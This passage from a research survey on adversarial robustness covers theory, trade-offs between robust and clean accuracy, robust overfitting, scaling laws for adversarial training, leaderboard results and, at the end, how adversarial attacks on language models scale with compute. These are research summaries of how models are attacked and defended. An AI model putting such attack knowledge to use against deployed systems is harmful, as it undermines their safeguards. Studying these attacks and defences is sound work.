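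Because the rule is arbitrary, a learner can't use one combination to predict the next. Photographs have more structure, so a network can learn what a cat looks like without memorising every cat. The construction proves that robust classifiers can be hard to learn even when they exist and accurate classifiers are easy to learn. It doesn't show how close CIFAR-10 comes to this worst case.

Two papers from 2026 instead consider learners that must choose from a limited set of classifiers. The usual measure of such a set's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that, in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the kind of perturbation.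 If some classifier in the set makes no errors, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by the target error rate is enough for either kind of learning. The previous bound for robust learning could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently proved the same result for the case where some classifier in the set is perfectly robust.

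Both methods train many classifiers and let them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability one half, train a classifier to be robust on what remains, and repeat with other random subsets. A single classifier can fail. Montasser recalls a set of classifiers, constructed in 2019, that has a VC dimension of 1, yet no learner that outputs one member of the set succeeds, however much data it has. Each classifier may have a weak spot near a new input, but if the weak spots are in different places, the majority is still right. An attacker has to find one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers.

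These results are consistent with the √d gap. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so the general bound allows on the order of d examples, far more than √d. The Gaussian model is unusual because ordinary learning is so easy in it. The coverage theorem puts no limit on the classifier's behaviour between the balls. The results show that limiting the set of classifiers lets correct answers on the training balls carry over to new inputs, at least after a vote.

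For actual networks, this is far from a guarantee. The theorems assume that each training run finds the classifier with the fewest robust errors, but PGD training only approximates this. Networks with millions of weights also have VC dimensions far above the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Montasser proves that for some problems, the number of classifiers in the vote must be exponential in the VC dimension, regardless of the amount of data. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks would help in practice. It seems worth trying, since the networks can be trained in parallel.

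### Robust accuracy against standard accuracy

More data can't help if the most accurate classifier isn't robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature agrees with it 95% of the time. Each of d other features equals a small number η times the label, plus noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these features alone barely predicts the label, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

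An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift all the weak features so that they look exactly like those of the other class. The averaging classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the attack can't reverse it, and a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

The conflict applies to every classifier. If a classifier's standard error rate is e, its robust accuracy is at most 19e, so 99% standard accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The bound comes from inputs whose strong feature is positive but whose weak features look negative. Without an attack, these are the 5% of negative examples with a misleading strong feature. An attacker can turn 95% of the positive examples into the same kind of input. A classifier that labels such inputs negative is right about the first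 group but wrong about the second, which is 19 times as large.

The released CIFAR-10 network is consistent with this, as its clean accuracy was 8 points below that of an ordinarily trained one. Prach and Lampert also found directions in CIFAR-10 that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images but are enough for accurate classification. An attacker can easily overwrite such features, so the weak features in the theorem have a counterpart in real images. But the theorem also assumes that no other features would allow a classifier to be both robust and very accurate, and human vision suggests that photographs do contain such features. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle features.

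### Are real image classes far apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off isn't inherent in image classification. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images of different classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
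| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |

The figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than 2ε, even on MNIST at the larger budget of 0.3. If whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the closest class stays correct under any change smaller than r, because the changed image is still closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that an accurate and robust classifier should exist for these datasets. They add that the two classes in the model of Tsipras and colleagues aren't separated in this way, because the noise has no upper limit and makes them overlap.

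I find this reply weaker than it looks. The proof assumes that whole classes are far apart, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. If we drew 50,000 examples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues with d = 10,000, any two would differ a lot in at least a few of the 10,000 noisy features. By a rough calculation, the closest pair from different classes would be about 4 apart, some 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. The data would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is proved for them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish what is true of the full distribution.

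Their training experiments are better evidence. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so much of the problem was a failure to generalise. They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training. In one network trained with TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both figures improved, the original network hadn't reached any unavoidable trade-off between them. But dropout left the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network roughly unchanged.

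Newer theory bounds the trade-off between robustness and accuracy for very flexible classifiers. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider two classes with unlimited data and allow any decision boundary. They prove that the best robust boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. Their proof improves any boundary further away by cutting a small ball out of one class's region. Their earlier bound shrank only as ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, which made it almost useless when d was large.

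The theorem limits how far the decision boundary moves, but not how many images end up on the wrong side of it. In the smooth case, the constant in the bound typically grows in proportion to the input dimension d. For CIFAR-10, d × ε is about 96, while no two images can be more than 1 apart under ℓ∞, so the bound rules nothing out unless the rest of the constant is tiny. With limited data, the proof needs at least (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with nearly 7,000 digits. The result does rule out a fixed loss that remains as ε goes to zero, provided the data satisfy its smoothness conditions.

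*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a fixed ε, adversarially trained linear transformers lose standard accuracy on Gaussian data even with unlimited examples, except in one special case. The size of this drop in accuracy may depend on ε, so the result is compatible with what Morris and colleagues found.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, develops a weaker goal called "probabilistic robustness", which requires the right answer for most perturbations within the budget instead of all of them. This eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy and needs much less computation than adversarial training. It is a sensible goal when the perturbations are random, such as sensor noise, but less so against an attacker, who will look for the few perturbations that still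 cause errors.

### Robustness in one norm against another

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved their claim about conflicting norms for two concentric spheres, one per class. If the radii are 1 and 3, the safest boundary under ℓ2 is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. Under ℓ∞, the points within a given distance form a cube, and in high dimensions a cube's corners are much further from its centre than its faces are. If one face of a cube touches the inner sphere at its north pole and the corners of the opposite face touch the outer sphere, the cube's centre is equally far from both classes under ℓ∞, so the safest ℓ∞ boundary passes through it.

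In three dimensions the centre is 0.87 from the inner sphere, but in 500 dimensions it is only 0.12. An ℓ2 attacker who starts at the pole can therefore cross the ideal ℓ∞ boundary with a change of 0.12, compared with 1 for the ideal ℓ2 boundary. The distance to the ℓ∞ boundary shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

The proof concerns the weakest points on the sphere. Along a diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the safest ℓ∞ boundary is at radius 2, the same as under ℓ2. So the theorem proves that no boundary is safest in both norms, but not that choosing the safest boundary for one norm makes a typical input much less safe in the other.

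Tramèr and Boneh proved a stronger conflict in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse all the weak features, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong one. A positive example with its weak features reversed looks exactly like a negative example with its strong feature reversed, so any answer is wrong for one of them. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which a classifier can match by ignoring its input. They proved almost the same result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts, since a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

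Real data are less restrictive than this simple theoretical model, as Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 network showed. They say that results for such simple distributions don't necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that behave like the features in the theoretical model.

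## What larger networks, more data and more compute achieve

The theorems do not rule out that a large enough network trained on enough images could be both accurate and robust. Mądry's group argued in 2017 that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does, and later work has tested how much scale helps.

### Network size

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" explains geometrically why robust classification needs a larger network. A straight line may separate two classes of points and still cut through the small regions within which an attack may move those points. A boundary that avoids every region has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

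Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. It started with two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but when trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.3, they gave the same answer for every image. The networks that Sharma and Chen trained at budgets of 0.4 and above failed in the same way.

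As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell. Size also helped a little without adversarial training, but only against one-step attacks.

The same trend appears on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four networks trained on three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 and tested on 1,000 images with the same budget.

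| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The networks differ in design as well as size, and the ResNet had a shorter training schedule. Still, PGD overstated robustness by 4.3 points for the smallest network and by only 1.6 for the two largest. If PGD were less reliable on large networks, it should have overstated their robustness by more.

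### Robust overfitting

Long training seldom harms an ordinary image classifier, whose accuracy on new images usually holds steady or improves even after it has memorised its training images. With adversarial training, however, accuracy on attacked test images can fall if training continues too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this when they repeated the Madry experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. At epoch 100, they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. Accuracy on test images under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

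| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The network has fitted its training images too closely, and the failure shows up on new images under the same PGD attack used in training. This problem differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training and from the overfitting to PGD that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell alleged.

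The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, which had reported 56.6% accuracy under attack and was widely regarded as a clear advance. TRADES itself depended on early stopping, and fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all recent improvements on PGD training. Their best figures are slightly inflated because they used the test images to choose the stopping point. Even so, the released Madry network had probably been trained past its best point, since its 50.0% accuracy under 7-step PGD is much closer to their final figure than to their best.

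Overfitting persisted despite changes to the network's size, penalties on large weights, or training on blends of two images. Used alone, none of these did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, although the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

### Generated training data

The success with extra images fits Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning can require more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, can produce millions more.

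*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) tested the effect with 20 million generated images. Training on the original images alone produced the best network before epoch 90 of 400, and further training made it worse. With the generated images, the network was best at the end of training, so stopping early gained almost nothing, and short runs ended before the network had learned enough.

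This works even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs, probably because the network is trained on so many different pictures that it can no longer lower its loss by memorising them.

Extra data stopped the decline in robust accuracy but left a large gap between training and test images. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested a network from the 2023 work on both sets. Under Auto-PGD, it correctly classified 94.7% of the original training images and 73.5% of the test images, a gap of 21 points. Without an attack, the figures were 99.4% and 93.3%, a gap of 6 points. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the gap by making the network rely less on misleading backgrounds while keeping the helpful ones.

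### Scaling laws for adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses scaling laws to estimate how much data and how large a network it would take to solve the problem of adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

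The study trained eight wide ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million generated images, and each run used almost every image only once. The study also varied image quality by using several generators and changing the number of steps each one took. Its measure of quality was FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. The seven image sources had FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. In total, the study took more than 200 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

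For perfect images, with an FID of zero, one of their fitted formulas is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and L is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75L. That attack typically gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack.

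For a network with 100 million parameters and 100 million perfect images, the loss is 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.70, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. Most of the loss comes from the constant 0.48, which neither a larger network nor more data can reduce. If the first two terms fell to zero, accuracy would be about 90%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues predict.

Accuracy approaches this plateau slowly. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both multiplies the compute by more than 350. With existing generators, the formula gives a plateau of only about 84%, so the 90% figure also assumes better training images. At 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the compute of the paper's best network, the predicted accuracy is about 80% with an existing generator and 86% with a perfect one.

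Adversarial training requires a lot of compute. These adversarially trained networks need about 7,800 operations per parameter for each training image, while a language model needs about 6 per parameter for each training token (a short piece of text). Each update takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one because it involves running ten attack steps and computing the TRADES loss. The rest of the difference, a factor of about 145, arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

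According to the formulas, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters and more data scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the record-holder. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%. The largest run used 500 million training images, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, nearly three points above the previous best, and 93.68% on clean images.

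The plateau is less certain than these results. A formula that predicts well within the range of the experiments may not predict well far outside it, and the group's estimate for reaching human performance, 10³⁰ operations, is about a billion times the compute of their largest run. Another of their formulas has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the plateau at about 87%. Both constants describe wide ResNets trained with one method, and a better architecture or training method could have a higher plateau.

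### Attacked images that fool people

To test whether the plateau reflects a real limit, the group looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people classified the attacked versions and then the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, classified the attacked versions.

On average, the people classified 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4's accuracy, calculated the same way, would be 85.31%.

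The researchers then counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, as when a picture labelled "horse" now looked like another animal. The others no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

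This was a small study, and all three people belonged to the research team. Their accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which means they misread more than a tenth of these images before any attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise. Part of the 10% human error therefore did not come from the attack, and the close match with the scaling law may be partly a coincidence.

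However, AutoAttack optimized its changes to fool the network, so the people faced only a kind of transfer attack. An attacker who could target human perception directly might find misleading changes for many more images, so the true limit could be lower than 90%.

In either case, 100% accuracy is the wrong target at a budget of 8/255, because a network would have to keep classifying a picture as a horse after it had stopped looking like one. The uniform grey squares on MNIST pose the same problem at a much larger budget. The human study also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that image classes are far apart, since a change of 8/255 sometimes makes people see a different class.

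A network with a high score can still see images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Each network's answer predicted it about half the time, but the average had to be one half because exactly one of the two networks matched the person on every trial. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

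### The best scores so far

The table lists the highest AutoAttack scores for trained networks that use no unusual additions at test time. It also gives the results of adding MeanSparse, a filter that Amini and colleagues apply after training.

| Dataset and network | ℓ∞ budget | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, the same network with MeanSparse | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
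| ImageNet, Swin-L with MeanSparse | 4/255 | 78.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT-g/14 | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still listed the CIFAR-10 network as the most robust of the existing CIFAR-10 networks in its comparison. The network scores about 30 points higher than the released Madry network, which scores 44.0% on the same test. Training it took over 10²¹ operations, which would take a single high-end AI processor about a month at full speed.

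Both higher CIFAR-10 figures come from additions to this network, and they deserve less trust. MeanSparse replaces any internal signal close to its average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. The replacement also makes the gradient zero there. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, and report that adaptive attacks lower its score slightly. They also found an improvement under black-box attacks, so masking probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

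Wang's own addition replaces the network's last layer with one that compares each image's features with those typical of each class. It reached 76.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obfuscates gradients and designed a special attack to compensate. The evaluation also used only a quarter of the test images and fewer attack steps than usual, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

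On ImageNet, the large gain in robustness came from using a larger model and more data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record.

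They reduced the compute this required by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks, followed by a short period with larger images and stronger attacks. In a trial with a smaller network, starting with images at half the usual width and height cut the compute for that stage by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. One attack step in the first stage worked as well as three. According to the code page of Wang and colleagues, the final network processed 5.12 billion images at a width of 84 pixels and about 45 million at full size or above. A rough calculation from the number of parameters and image patches puts this at 2 to 3 × 10²¹ operations, similar to the compute used for the CIFAR-10 record.

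The ImageNet network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but it scored 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, 13 to 14 points above earlier networks trained the same way. Robustness may therefore carry over between norms better at large scale. However, the ℓ2 budget was only 2, and the training attacks were much larger by that measure, because changing every value in a 224-pixel-wide colour image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.

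Even with larger networks, more data and more compute, adversarial training still reduces accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary networks classify nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 6 percentage points more than the most robust network. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and still found a substantial loss of accuracy on clean images.

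### Language models

Language models follow a partly similar pattern. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) studied models whose parameter counts spanned three orders of magnitude. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. When adversarially trained, they needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness, and their robustness often transferred better to kinds of attack they had not trained on.

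Using more compute steadily improved attacks, even against adversarially trained models. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the earlier success rate with less than twice the attack compute, which gave the attacker the advantage at the model sizes studied. But adversarial training became more effective as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the advantage could eventually pass to the defender.
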